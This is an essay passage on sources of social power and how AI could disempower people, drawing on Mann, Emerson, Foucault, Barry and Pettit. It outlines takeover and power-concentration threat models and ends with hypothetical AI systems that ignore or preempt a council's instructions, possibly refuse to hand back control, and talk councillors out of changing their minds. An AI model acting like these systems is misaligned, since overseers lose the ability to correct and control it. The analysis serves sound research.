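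This design deals with several objections to Lukes. The residents judge the influence for themselves, and a group with no stake in the result should write the briefing, so that it does not become Benton's third party. The researchers would also need some advisers that use only accurate claims, because people often resent having been steered and may reject a good argument for that reason alone.

The test cannot measure influence that began before the test started. Three months without an adviser is a long time for someone who first used one last year, but a resident who has taken advice from the same system since childhood would still be influenced by it in any group, including the one with no adviser.

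## Where does human power in a society come from, and could AI replace it?

In the Appalachian valley Gaventa studied, the coal company's influence over what people believed grew out of other kinds of power, such as its control of jobs and housing. To work out how much power people would lose if AI did most of a society's work, we need to know where power comes from and how much of it depends on people.

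### Four overlapping networks

In *The Sources of Social Power*, a multi-volume history of power, the sociologist Michael Mann traces power to four sources: ideological, economic, military and political. He defines power almost as Dahl did, but he is mainly interested in the organisations that give people power.

Domhoff's *The Four Networks Theory of Power* describes Mann's four kinds of power as overlapping networks with different borders. A steelworker may belong to a church whose head lives abroad, work for a company with factories in ten countries, and pay taxes to a state whose authority stops at the border. One kind of power can also turn into another, as when merchants pay for an army or an army seizes a state. Mann thinks none of the four is always more basic than the others.

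The economy, culture and states, the three systems that Kulveit and colleagues discuss, nearly match this list.

| Mann's source | What it organises | Place in Kulveit and colleagues | What people now supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological | Meaning, norms and rituals | Culture | Belief, attention, creative work |
| Economic | Production, distribution and consumption | Economy | Labour, spending |
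| Military | Organised violence | States | Soldiers and police who obey orders |
| Political | Rules for a territory, made at a centre | States | Taxes, officials, compliance |

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, name almost the same four kinds of power, but they include control over what people can know in ideological power. They define extreme power concentration as AI giving one actor or a small group enough power to severely disempower most people, in a way that reinforces itself and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. This definition requires a winner, whereas gradual disempowerment can happen without one. It also allows the winner to hold only one kind of power, whereas Mann doubts that any single source can determine the structure of a whole society. The two views are compatible if the winner can convert one kind of power into the rest,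 for example by using a fortune to buy newspapers, politicians and weapons.

Stead and Hobbs add that the actor has to use its power to disempower people. Pettit would disagree, because on his theory a population at the mercy of one company is dominated even if the company leaves everyone alone.

### Why the army deserves its own entry

Kulveit and colleagues treat armies, police forces and intelligence services as parts of the state, whereas Mann separates military from political power. His separation is contentious, as Schroeder notes in *The IEMP model and its critics*, and modern states usually monopolise organised violence. But Domhoff gives four historical reasons for separating the two. The first states had little or no military capability, and most later ones did not control every armed force in their territory. Some armies made conquests without any state controlling them. Even an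 army that officially answers to the state is usually separate from its other institutions, which is why generals can overthrow politicians.

The last reason matters most for AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which relying on human security forces limits a government. The government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers come from, and soldiers can refuse orders. An AI-run army would remove both limits, even if the government still needed human taxpayers and clerks. Conversely, AI could run the tax office while the army remained human. A single measure of human influence over "the state" would not distinguish these cases.

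An army cannot run a country by itself. Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, points out that armies can control daily life only near where they are stationed, although they can threaten punishment much further away. His example is Britain's expedition to the Falkland Islands, which could defeat Argentina but not give the islands a political future. A ruler with an obedient AI army would still need people or other AI systems to collect taxes and keep the water running.

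### Power over society and power through it

Mann also distinguishes between ways of exercising power from any source. Distributive power is power-over, while collective power, which people gain by cooperating, is close to power-with. Collective power grew greatly between 1900 and 2010, as better farming and industry helped the world's population grow from 1.6 billion to almost 7 billion and people came to live about twice as long. Workers and employers fought over the benefits throughout. AI could increase collective power again while ordinary people's share of distributive power shrinks, as in relative disempowerment.

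Extensive power organises many people over large distances, and intensive power gets a high level of commitment from them. Governments have often needed both. Mann thinks Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably traded some of their reach into society for freedom from outside control. Neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did, where rulers were weaker and the public participated more. If wars and economies depend on people's commitment, a government has a reason to earn it. An AI workforce could give a government enormous reach without needing anyone's commitment.

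Power is authoritative when someone gives commands and others knowingly obey, as in an army. It is diffused when it spreads without a commander, as socialism did among workers in many countries, or as market prices do. A company that automates because its competitors have is responding to diffused power, so its manager may have little choice even if workers protest.

The distinction between despotic and infrastructural power bears most directly on AI. A state's rulers have despotic power to the extent that they can act without routinely negotiating with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. A Chinese emperor could in principle do as he liked with anyone, but had difficulty reaching people far away. A modern democracy can tax people's incomes at source, which no state could do before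 about 1850, but its leaders cannot have an opponent executed at will. Schroeder describes the two as power "over" society and power "through" it.

Mann uses these two kinds of power to define four types of state. Feudal states had little of either, and ancient empires such as Rome had mainly despotic power. Modern democracies have mainly infrastructural power, while Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union came close to having both.

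AI would almost certainly increase infrastructural power, because a state that can read every tax return and watch every street can enforce more of its decisions. It need not increase despotic power, since the two can change independently. But Mann warns that as a state makes and enforces more rules, it becomes more likely to have despotic power over individuals and marginal groups. An AI-run state could also stop working "through" society, because it could enforce its rules without thousands of officials and a broadly cooperative public. It would then have less reason to negotiate with them.

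### Would the technology spread?

History gives some reason to hope that rulers could not keep AI to themselves. Mann's example is writing, which began in Mesopotamian temple storehouses, where scribes recorded who owned what and who owed what to the community. For a long time only state officials could read, and their skill helped hold the first empires together. By around 1000 BC, traders, village priests and small trading peoples such as the Phoenicians were using simpler alphabets, and their power came to rival that of the empires. Mann concludes that states generally fail to keep control of their own inventions of this kind. He also gives the opposite case, in which the Soviet state adopted accounting and surveillance methods that Western companies had pioneered.

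AI has already spread faster than writing did, and anyone can download some capable models. It may spread to everyone and still leave most people with less to offer, because the companies and governments they bargain with have it too. Writing, by contrast, made the people who learned it more useful. A village priest who could read could do things that nobody else in the village could.

### How being needed gives people leverage

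The sociologist Richard Emerson set out how this kind of bargaining works. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962), he argued that power belongs to a relationship, so it makes no sense to call someone powerful without saying over whom. His rule is that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A:

*P*(A over B) = *D*(B on A)

B depends more on A the more B wants what A supplies, and less the more easily B can get it elsewhere. An alternative that is expensive or slow to switch to reduces this dependence only a little. Emerson defines A's power over B as the amount of B's resistance that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries.

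Suppose the city's employees threaten to strike. Each day of the strike would cost the city £100,000 and cost the employees £40,000 in lost pay. Money is only a rough measure of dependence, but by this measure the employees have a £60,000 advantage each day. If the city expects the strike to last ten days, it expects to lose £1 million, so it would do better to accept a pay claim that costs £500,000.

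Now suppose that AI could do 80% of the work, and the cost of a stoppage fell in proportion, to £20,000 a day. A ten-day strike would cost the city £200,000, so refusing the same claim would be cheaper than granting it. The employees would still lose £40,000 a day, so the city would now have an advantage of £20,000 a day. The employees would lose their leverage once it became possible to replace them, even if the city dismissed no one, and figures for jobs and pay might not change until the next dispute.

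However, the cost of a stoppage may not fall in proportion. If the remaining fifth of the work includes restarting the water pumps, and only three engineers can do it, a strike might still cost nearly £100,000 a day. Those three engineers would hold most of the leverage that the whole workforce used to share. AI could therefore concentrate power among a few employees before taking it from all of them.

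Some of the leverage also passes to whoever supplies the AI. If the city closes its finance office and only one company's system can produce a budget, that company's power over the city equals the city's dependence on the system. A second supplier that could take over within a week would reduce this power but would not restore the finance staff's leverage.

Emerson lists four ways the weaker party in a relationship can restore balance. It can want less of what the stronger party supplies, find it elsewhere, make the stronger party place more value on what the weaker party offers, or cut off the stronger party's alternatives. Trade unions have relied heavily on the last of these, since an employer cannot hire replacements if every suitable worker has joined the strike. But even a union of every worker in the country would not stop an employer from using AI, unless the union controlled the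 AI systems or a law banned using them to break strikes.

People may instead change their values so that the stronger party's demands hurt less. Emerson treats this separately because it leaves the imbalance unchanged, so the weaker party is still just as easy to exploit.

Europe's armoured knights are an early example of a powerful group that lost its military advantage to a replacement. As Domhoff recounts from Mann's history, lords on horseback had dominated the peasants with their own armed forces and did not need a state to protect their land. Between 1302 and 1315, disciplined foot soldiers with spears defeated mounted nobles in a series of battles. The nobles lost much of their independent military power. They kept their land, but increasingly had to turn to the state, which could raise standing armies of infantry, to help protect it.

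### What happens when a government lives on oil?

Governments that live on oil money, which political scientists call rentier states, are the closest existing equivalent to a government that does not need most of its citizens' work. Much of their income comes from rents, meaning payments far above the cost of production, usually from foreigners. Only a few people are involved in producing this wealth. These governments can keep taxes low, spend freely on their supporters and pay for strong security forces. According to the theory, this gives citizens less reason to demand a say and less chance of getting one. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as a precedent for governments that live on AI profits.

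Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He compared each country's oil exports with its democracy score five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10, allowing for income, religion, earlier politics and several other factors. If a country's oil exports were worth about 45% of its GDP, as in Kuwait, his model predicted a score 1.5 points lower than without the oil. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of farm products did not. This fits the dependence rule, because farming employs many more people for the same value of exports.

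Ross also looked for the mechanism behind oil's effect on democracy. Countries that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, but accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%, and the influence of taxation largely disappeared within two or three years. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces but did not have a larger share of their workers in the military.

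In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2009) objected that comparing different countries cannot establish a cause. Saudi Arabia and Sweden differ in many ways besides oil, and researchers cannot control for all of them. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, and found that countries did not become less democratic as they grew more dependent on natural resources. Ross had reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he controlled for the fixed differences between countries.

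In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, which went back to 1800, and argued that both sides were partly right. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries with it. The effect remained when Andersen and Ross compared each country with its own past.

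This is good evidence for the dependence rule, because a similar resource had different political effects depending on who received the money. It isn't conclusive, since many countries without oil in Latin America and eastern Europe became democratic around the same time for other reasons. For AI, the evidence suggests looking at which governments can tax the profits. A country that imports all its AI services might collect very little. Its government would still need its citizens' taxes, but it could also become dependent on a foreign company.

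Most of this evidence concerns dictatorships that survive rather than democracies that fail. A later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), concluded that oil makes authoritarian governments more durable. *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, by Smith and Waldner, points out that the United States and Canada remained democratic while natural resources helped make them rich, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. In Ross's original study, large oil discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway or Britain.

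Norway is an encouraging example, but it doesn't show what would happen if nobody's work were needed. Its fuel exports were worth 13% of GDP in 1995, so most of its economy still depended on other work. Even Kuwait's government needs people to staff its ministries and police the streets. AI could replace these workers too, so it could reduce a government's dependence on its people much more than oil does.

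### Don't pensioners do well without being needed?

Millions of pensioners already live well although no employer needs them. They own houses and savings, courts protect their property, and politicians compete for their votes. Mann lists economic redistribution among the four most persistent activities of states, and notes that it often protects economically inactive people. He also observes that leaders in capitalist democracies do not dare to seize their enemies' property openly or overturn the constitution. If law, property and votes can protect pensioners, they might protect everyone else when AI does the work.

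Part of this objection fits Emerson's rule, which covers anything one party wants from another, not just labour. Politicians depend on pensioners for votes. But they need votes only as long as losing an election means losing office, and that depends on whether other people enforce the result. A president who lost and refused to leave would need officials to keep carrying out orders and police to keep protesters away. Many of these officials and police have elderly parents, and nearly all of them expect to grow old. Pensioners therefore benefit from the leverage of people whose work is still needed.

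If nobody were needed, there would be no such group to rely on. The example of pensioners shows that one part of a population can be secure without doing useful work, but leaves open whether the whole population could. Stead and Hobbs describe two levels of this danger. "Human redundancy" is the loss of the leverage that people in general have had as workers, consumers and soldiers. "Unitary leadership" means that a ruler no longer needs even the generals, senior officials and intelligence chiefs who could once stage a coup.

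Still, the law does not depend only on who could win by force today. Owners of AI companies want courts to protect their shares from the government and from one another, and courts that do this reliably may also protect pensioners' savings. Institutions can also outlast the conditions that produced them. But a court can protect shareholders and still allow governments to cut pensions, and nobody knows how long voting rights would last in a state that did not need its voters. When Mann wrote in 1984, several rich countries had had full universal suffrage for only about forty years. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that people would lose their rights as soon as they lost their jobs, but a weaker reason to expect them to keep those rights for ever.

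### Counting who is needed

Researchers can measure dependence more directly than beliefs or real interests. The city could first list its essential functions, such as water, payroll, policing and drafting the budget. For each one, it could hold a drill in which the human staff stay at home, then record what fails, how soon and at what cost. This would show whether a stoppage costs £100,000 a day or £20,000, and whether most of that cost comes from the absence of three engineers. Switching off the AI systems in a second drill would show how much leverage their suppliers have.

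Tax records provide another measure. Suppose residents and local shops supply 90% of a city's revenue, and then a new data centre starts to pay more tax than all of them together. The city council would lose a strong reason to worry about residents moving away. National statistics could easily miss this change. Ross's measure of taxation, for example, combines personal and corporate taxes, so a government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would look the same as one funded by taxes on its citizens' work. A better measure would estimate how much revenue would disappear if people stopped working and spending.

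The number of people whose refusal could stop a government's orders may be the hardest thing to count. Suppose a government needs 200 police officers to clear a square and has 1,000 to choose from. The order fails if 801 refuse. After the police switch to drones, the government needs two operators out of ten, so nine refusals are enough. The smaller number doesn't mean people can stop the order more easily, because the government has to find only two willing people in the whole country and can choose all ten operators for their loyalty. Researchers should therefore record how many willing people each order requires, who selects them and how quickly the government could replace them.

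If the drones need no operators, people cannot stop the order by refusing to carry it out. Developers could train the AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, which would restore some of the protection that human officers provided. But whoever could retrain the systems would decide which orders they refused.

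## What would disempowerment mean if nobody holds power?

If we count the officials a government needs, or the engineers who can restart the city's pumps, we treat power as something that particular people have and could lose. The French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault (1926–1984) rejected this view. He thought that political theorists still imagined power as something a king owns and uses to forbid things. In the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), he argues that people exercise power from countless points, in unequal and shifting relations such as those between parents and children or doctors and patients. In his view, nobody acquires, seizes or shares power, and the word is only a name for the overall situation that these relations add up to.

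### Files, exams and a watchtower

A year earlier, in *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault had traced how prisons, schools, barracks and hospitals trained people to behave. He describes a late seventeenth-century order for towns struck by plague. An official locked each household in and took away the key. Every day he called the residents to their windows by name, and if someone did not appear, he had to find out why. His reports went to the magistrates, who kept a record of every inhabitant. Hospitals and schools later kept similar files. They examined patients and pupils, compared them with an average and tried to correct those who fell short.

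Foucault's most famous example is the panopticon, a prison designed by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Its cells form a ring around a tower from which a guard can see every prisoner. The prisoners can see the tower but not whether anyone is in it, so they have to behave as if someone always is, and they end up supervising themselves. Foucault concludes that the effect would be the same whoever ran the tower, even if the director's friends or servants took over.

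Replacing the guard with an AI system would therefore change less than we might expect, because the prisoners were already dealing with an arrangement rather than a particular person. But Bentham relied on uncertainty because a guard can watch only a few cells at a time. An AI system could watch all of them at once, so prisoners who suspected they were being watched would always be right.

Foucault objected to describing power only as something that represses or censors, because it also produces things. Schools produce pupils who can sit still and read, and who think of themselves as good or bad at maths. Exams produce knowledge about these pupils, which then affects what happens to them. Foucault thought that power and knowledge develop together, but he did not conclude that such knowledge must be false.

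In *Right of Death and Power over Life*, Foucault extends this account to whole populations. Kings had shown their power over life by killing people or sparing them. From the seventeenth century, rulers increasingly exercised power by keeping people alive and making them more productive. Discipline trained individual bodies, while a second set of techniques dealt with birth rates, public health, housing and migration. Foucault called the combination "biopower". It relies more on norms, which can rank the whole population, than on laws, which separate offenders from everyone else.

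Long and healthy lives therefore don't show that people have escaped power. If a government used AI to run a health service that added ten years to everyone's life, it would be exercising a great deal of biopower. That isn't necessarily bad, and people can turn the aims of biopower against their rulers, as they did when they claimed a right to health.

In his last years, Foucault used "government" for any attempt to guide how others behave, whether by ministers, teachers or parents. A common summary is the "conduct of conduct". Government in this sense influences what people choose to do, often by arranging their options, whereas violence acts directly on their bodies. A city that let AI systems set default rent plans and rank schools for parents would be governing its residents in this way, even if they were free to ignore the defaults and rankings.

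### Boundaries that limit everyone

In *The Fourth Face of Power* (1992), the political theorist Peter Digeser sets this account beside the three dimensions of power. To study this fourth face, Digeser proposes asking what kind of person a practice produces. The question also applies to people who seem powerful, since a prison has to train its guards as well as its prisoners.

The political scientist Clarissa Hayward objects to the word "face" because it suggests that power is an instrument which powerful people use on others. *De-Facing Power* (2000) defines power as a network of social boundaries that limit what is possible for everyone, "powerful" and "powerless" alike. According to the publisher's description, these boundaries include norms, identities and institutions.

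Hayward developed the argument in her 1998 dissertation, also called *De-Facing Power*, by studying a school in a poor urban area and one in a wealthy suburb. Teachers at the urban school enforced strict rules, but they were responding to poverty and danger they had not created. The suburban pupils had more say over their day, yet they and their teachers treated the school's standards of success as beyond question. A researcher who looked only for teachers giving orders would have found more power in the urban school and missed much of it in the suburban one.

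Dowding would describe these cases differently. *Power and Luck* (2005) reports his view that people have power within structures, and that talk of the power of structures is redundant or misleading. On this view, a manager who must automate or go bankrupt has little power, and the market has none. This account is simpler and makes responsibility easier to assign. But the difference matters little for the question of disempowerment, because both theorists would agree that the manager cannot change the situation alone.

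### What becomes of human disempowerment?

If Foucault is right, humanity never held power that it could hand over to AI. Researchers would have to look at many separate power relations, which may change in different directions. Foucault recommends studying how these relations shift rather than asking who has power and who lacks it. In the nineteenth century, for example, doctors advised parents on how to watch their children's sexuality. Psychiatrists who examined the children later questioned the parents' own sexuality. Similarly, parents could use an AI tutor to monitor a child's homework, and the school could then use the tutor's records to assess the parents.

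Foucault also undermines the baseline against which we would measure a loss of power. He writes in *Discipline and Punish* that the person we are invited to free is already the effect of a deeper subjection. *Who's in Charge?* counts people as disempowered if an AI assistant makes their value judgments inauthentic. Foucault would ask where their authentic values came from, and the answer would include parents, schools and advertisers. An experiment can still compare people who use an assistant with people who do not, but others have shaped both groups, so we cannot assume that the non-users are freer.

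An unplanned loss of power is much less puzzling on this view. Foucault calls power relations "both intentional and nonsubjective". People have aims when they exercise power, and often state them openly. Their local tactics combine into a strategy that looks deliberate, although nobody invented it. Gradual disempowerment, in which firms and agencies replace people for separate reasons, fits this description well.

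In John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath*, a tenant farmer facing eviction asks whom he should shoot. The tractor driver takes orders from the bank, the bank's president takes orders from further east, and there may be nobody to shoot. In the dialogue *Nobody to Shoot* (2008), Hayward and Lukes regret that Foucault's followers and the Anglo-American theorists of power had not confronted each other directly. Lukes would still look for someone who could have prevented the eviction.

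Disempowerment also doesn't have to benefit anyone. Bahrami (2025) argues that AI can help certain ideas dominate a society, but that this dominance is unstable and does not automatically serve the ruling elite.

Still, Foucault accepted that people sometimes take control on purpose. In a 1984 interview, *The Ethics of the Concern for Self as a Practice of Freedom*, he described how a group can block a whole field of power relations by economic, political or military means. A general with an obedient army of drones could do this. His theory therefore allows for a deliberate seizure of power with AI, but it gives little help in predicting one.

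### Why would any arrangement be worse than another?

If power is everywhere and shapes everybody, as Foucault held, it is hard to say what would be wrong with a society run by AI. Nancy Fraser asked why, on his account, people should struggle instead of submitting. Charles Taylor found the account incoherent, because Foucault seemed to claim neutrality while plainly condemning the institutions he described. Lukes read Foucault as leaving people no way to judge between ways of life, since nobody could reason independently of power. Lukes also thought Foucault's claim that power produces people exaggerated a familiar observation, that people grow up into roles and norms.

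Foucault is partly to blame. Wolf notes in *Foucault's Ethics of Power* that Foucault never clearly set out an account of power, and Foucault admitted in a 1984 interview that he might not have used the right words at first. In *A minimum of domination*, Freyenhagen (2026) replies to the critics that Foucault did eventually state a standard. Foucault said in the 1984 interview that no society could exist without power relations, and that people should find ways to conduct them "with as little domination as possible".

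Foucault meant something different by domination from what Pettit meant. In an ordinary power relation, each side can resist the other and sometimes reverse their positions, whereas in a state of domination the relation has become fixed. Freyenhagen's example of an ordinary relation is a professor and a student. The professor has more power, but the student can ignore advice, contest a mark or make a formal complaint. Foucault's example of domination is marriage in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A wife could deceive her husband, take money from him or refuse him sex, but nothing she did reversed the situation.

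Foucault wavered over whether domination is a separate category or one end of a scale. Freyenhagen thinks a scale makes better sense of Foucault's work, and identifies two things that vary along it: how freely people can resist or act differently, and how easily the roles can change. A relationship can allow much of one and little of the other. For example, many people today would find it hard to change the roles within their marriage but could leave it.

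This answers the charge that Foucault had no standard. It does not explain why anyone should accept his, but Freyenhagen thinks people can oppose an evil without first justifying their opposition with a general theory. Critics may not be satisfied, but even if they are right, people who disagree about what a good society looks like have a practical reason to care about reversibility, because they all have an interest in being able to correct an arrangement that turns out badly.

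Reversibility is not always desirable, though. Most people would want a ban on slavery to be very hard to undo. Freyenhagen also accepts that domination can be the lesser evil, as when someone restrains an attacker to prevent a rape. A test of reversibility can therefore help detect a loss of power, but it does not show whether the loss is bad.

### Can people still change the arrangement?

Foucault's distinction suggests that researchers can test for disempowerment by asking whether the people who live under an arrangement can still contest and change it. This test works even if nobody owns power and everyone has been influenced by others. Hayward similarly focuses on whether people can help shape the institutions that govern them.

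Suppose the AI system that allocates the city's public housing makes 5,000 decisions a year, and tenants appeal against 400 of them and win 60. The tenants can resist, but the city could grant all 400 appeals and still keep the rule that caused them, such as one that gives low priority to people who have moved often. Like the wife in Foucault's example, the tenants may have many ways around the system and no way to change it. Researchers should record how often complaints lead to a new rule, who has to approve it and how long that takes. Ten complaints that got a rule changed within a year would be better evidence of power than another hundred successful appeals.

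This differs from the probability *Q* that Sienicki and Sienicki use, which concerns permanent loss for the whole species. Tenants who lived under domination for twenty years and then escaped it would have lost power during those years, even if *Q* had stayed high throughout.

People can also make an arrangement harder to change by believing that it is fixed. Freyenhagen takes this to be what Foucault often meant by "effects of domination". If councillors assume that the city can never again write a budget without AI, they have no reason to keep the staff who could write one, and the assumption comes true. An estimate of what it would take to go back might prevent this, but it would not help if the council had already lost the means to go back.

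### Governing people through their data

Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns applied Foucault's idea of government to data systems in *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation* (2013). They describe how organisations collect huge amounts of data, often before deciding what to use it for, and have software search it for correlations. The organisations use the resulting profiles to anticipate what people will do and adjust those people's surroundings in advance, for instance by changing a price or sending an alert.

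Discipline needed pupils and prisoners who knew the norm and tried to meet it. According to Rouvroy and Berns, algorithmic governmentality can work without this awareness or effort. It uses fragments of data about people and profiles that cover many people, and nobody has to understand the profile they fit. The norm appears to come straight from the data, so nobody has to defend it. People then have fewer occasions to object, because they may not know a rule has affected them. Tumin and Edelmann also think it is no longer enough to ask "Who decided?" when studying what they call pre-emptive power.

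People sometimes notice more than this theory suggests. In August 2020, after the British government had cancelled exams because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to award A-level grades. Almost 40% of the grades were lower than teachers had recommended. Students protested, and within a week the government went back to the teachers' grades. This was not a state of domination in Foucault's sense, because the students got the arrangement changed. But they had all received their results on the same day and could compare them with their teachers' predictions. Someone who sees fewer job advertisements because of a profile has no such evidence.

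The theory fits AI advisers less well, because they talk to people and give reasons. They are more like the confessors Foucault studied, who learned about believers by hearing their thoughts and desires, and guided them. A councillor who tells her AI adviser about her doubts likewise gives it, or the company that runs it, knowledge that would help to steer her.

### Is similar writing a sign of lost power?

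If power produces norms, people might lose some of it long before they complain, and the loss might show in what they write. In several experiments, people wrote more alike when they used AI.

In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write a very short story. Some worked alone, while others could ask GPT-4 for one idea or for up to five. Readers rated the stories by writers with access to five ideas as 8.1% more novel than the unaided stories. But the stories by writers with access to one idea were 10.7% more similar to one another than the unaided stories were.

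*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, compares argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with the language model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions. Only InstructGPT made the essays noticeably more alike. The added similarity came mainly from text the model supplied, and the passages people wrote themselves were about as varied as when they wrote without it.

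These results do not show a loss of power. English spelling became far more uniform after printing spread, but most writers probably gained more from having more readers than they lost in freedom. Varied writing would not prove that people had kept their power, either. Foucault thought discipline makes people more distinct, because it involves keeping a file on each person and treating each one differently. An AI assistant that learned every user's style and adapted its persuasion to it could influence all of them without making their writing any less varied.

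Asking whose style people move towards is more informative. In a 2025 experiment with 118 people from India and the United States, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha found that AI suggestions led Indian participants to adopt Western writing styles and saved American participants more effort. This is closer to what Hayward means by a boundary, since the Americans could write much as before while the Indians had to accept an unfamiliar norm or spend time resisting it. But participants could still reject any suggestion.

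The similarity may persist after people stop using AI. For *When ChatGPT Is Gone* (2024), Qinghan Liu and colleagues studied 61 students. Those who used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days did better than those who did not. When they worked without it on the seventh day and again a month later, their advantage was gone, but their ideas were still more alike. The study was small and, like the others, used models that are now several generations old. It also did not test whether the students could have produced more varied ideas if they had tried.

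A better experiment would show writers how an assistant had narrowed their work, let them change its settings or stop using it, and then measure how much of the lost variety returned. The similarity would be weak evidence of lost power if writers were content with the common style. But if they wanted to write differently and could not, perhaps because employers and readers had come to expect that style, they would have lost some control over how they write.

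## Have people lost power if they still get what they want?

Writers who are content with the style of their AI assistant have what they want, whether or not they could have had anything else. The political philosopher Brian Barry discussed this kind of case in an article that asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. As Lukes and LaDawn Haglund report in *Power and Luck*, Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you do try. Together they make up success, the probability of getting what you want when you try:

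success = luck + decisiveness

Barry thought that people have more power the more opposition they could overcome, so someone whose friends run everything can be very successful without being powerful. If Mexico's interests match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier but not more powerful. This kind of luck can end abruptly, as it did in 2001 for the Taliban, whose interests had been compatible enough with American ones in the 1990s.

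### Luck that lasts

Dowding argues that luck can also be systematic, meaning that some people, because of their place in society, regularly get what they want without acting. His main example is capitalists. Politicians who face an election every few years cannot risk the disruption of moving to a socialist economy, so business owners are safe from that change even if they do nothing. Dowding counts them as powerful too, rather than only lucky, if they can respond when someone challenges their interests.

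Lukes and Haglund object that capitalists constrain governments simply by carrying on their normal business, because a government's chances of re-election depend on how capitalists invest. They also think that "luck" explains nothing. Scandinavian countries distribute income quite differently from other capitalist countries, which suggests that political choices determine how much power capitalists have.

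Barry disagreed with Dowding too. He argued in *Capitalists rule ok?* that the reasons for denying that capitalists have power over governments are equally good reasons for denying that voters do, or that consumers have power over producers. Dowding accepts that voters collectively have power over governments. Barry calls this ironic in a sequel, *Capitalists Rule. OK?* (2003), because he considers the claim about voters by far the most tenuous of the three.

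This dispute affects how much power people have to lose to AI. In Kulveit and colleagues' example, a customer can reliably buy a cup of coffee. She is merely lucky, because the café would open without her, but all the customers together could close it by staying away. They are, in the words of the title of Dowding's later reply to commentators, *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*. Suppose AI companies came to do most of the buying in the economy, and cafés stayed open only because the companies' managers liked having them around. Every customer would still get coffee, but together they would have lost their power over the cafés and would only be lucky.

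### Three AI systems

Suppose the city lets an AI system settle 100 small budget items, such as whether a library opens on Sundays. Each item has two options, and the city could choose one of three systems.

The obedient system chooses cheap options by default, which the council usually dislikes. The council gets the option it wants 20% of the time if it says nothing and 80% of the time if it asks.

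The unresponsive system ignores instructions. Its developers built it to match the wishes the councillors had when they bought it, and it matches them 95% of the time.

The benevolent system also acts without waiting for instructions, but it works out what the councillors want now and provides it 95% of the time, because it is disposed to please them.

| System | Luck | Decisiveness | Success | Effect of the council's current wishes | Success after the council changes its mind on 40 items |
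|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Unresponsive | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Benevolent | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

At first, the council gets more of what it wants from the unresponsive system than from the obedient one, although it cannot influence the unresponsive system. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) offers another way to describe this, by counting the outcomes a person could bring about given what everyone else wants. In a yes-or-no vote, a decisive voter has two outcomes open to her and any other voter has one. Under the unresponsive system, the councillors have one outcome open to them on each item, usually the one they like.

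The councillors discover the difference when they change their minds. If they reverse their view on 40 items, the unresponsive system still satisfies them on 57 of the other 60, but on only 2 of the 40. Their success falls from 95% to 59%, and asking for what they now want does not raise it. They do not earn even the partial credit that Abizadeh and Vetta give for contributions that are not decisive, because the system ignores everything they do.

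### The benevolent ruler

Barry's definitions give the benevolent system the same scores as the unresponsive one, since the council's trying makes no difference with either. This seems wrong, because the benevolent system would have chosen the other option if the councillors had wanted it. Dahl's revised definition of power includes this kind of influence, because it counts the effect of A's preferences on B as well as the effect of A's actions. Under the benevolent system, an option has a 95% chance of being chosen if the council wants it and a 5% chance if the council wants the alternative, so the effect of the council's wishes is 0.90.

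A theorist who thinks of power as an ability could therefore say that the councillors have a great deal of it, at least while the system keeps giving them what they want. But wanting something is different from choosing it. A councillor who would like cheap parking might decide to vote for expensive parking for the sake of cleaner air. If the system acts on her first inclination, it gives her what she wants but takes away her chance to decide against it.

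Theorists of domination would be much less satisfied. Pettit holds that people with a kind master are still dominated, and the councillors are at the mercy of a system that could stop pleasing them whenever its aims changed. Dowding's definition of power supports a similar conclusion. He asks how likely people are to get what they want if they act, when everyone else's preferences can vary but the rest of the world stays the same. If the AI system counts as one of the others, the councillors fail this test, because they would stop getting what they want if the system's preferences changed.

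The obedient system might fail Pettit's test too. If it obeys only because it is inclined to, the council depends on its disposition just as much as it would with the benevolent system. The council is in a better position only if it could override or replace a system that stopped obeying. It would also help to know whether the benevolent system would let the councillors govern without it. If it would refuse, it has kept the most important decision for itself, even if it grants every other request. If it would agree, it still fails Pettit's test, because the councillors need its permission.

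### What "aligned" leaves open

Kulveit and colleagues call a societal system aligned to the degree that it satisfies human preferences. By that definition, replacing the obedient system with the unresponsive one would make the city better aligned, because satisfaction would rise from 80% to 95%. But the council's decisiveness would fall from 0.6 to zero. Satisfaction could stay high even after the councillors started to change their minds, if the system also learned to talk them out of it.

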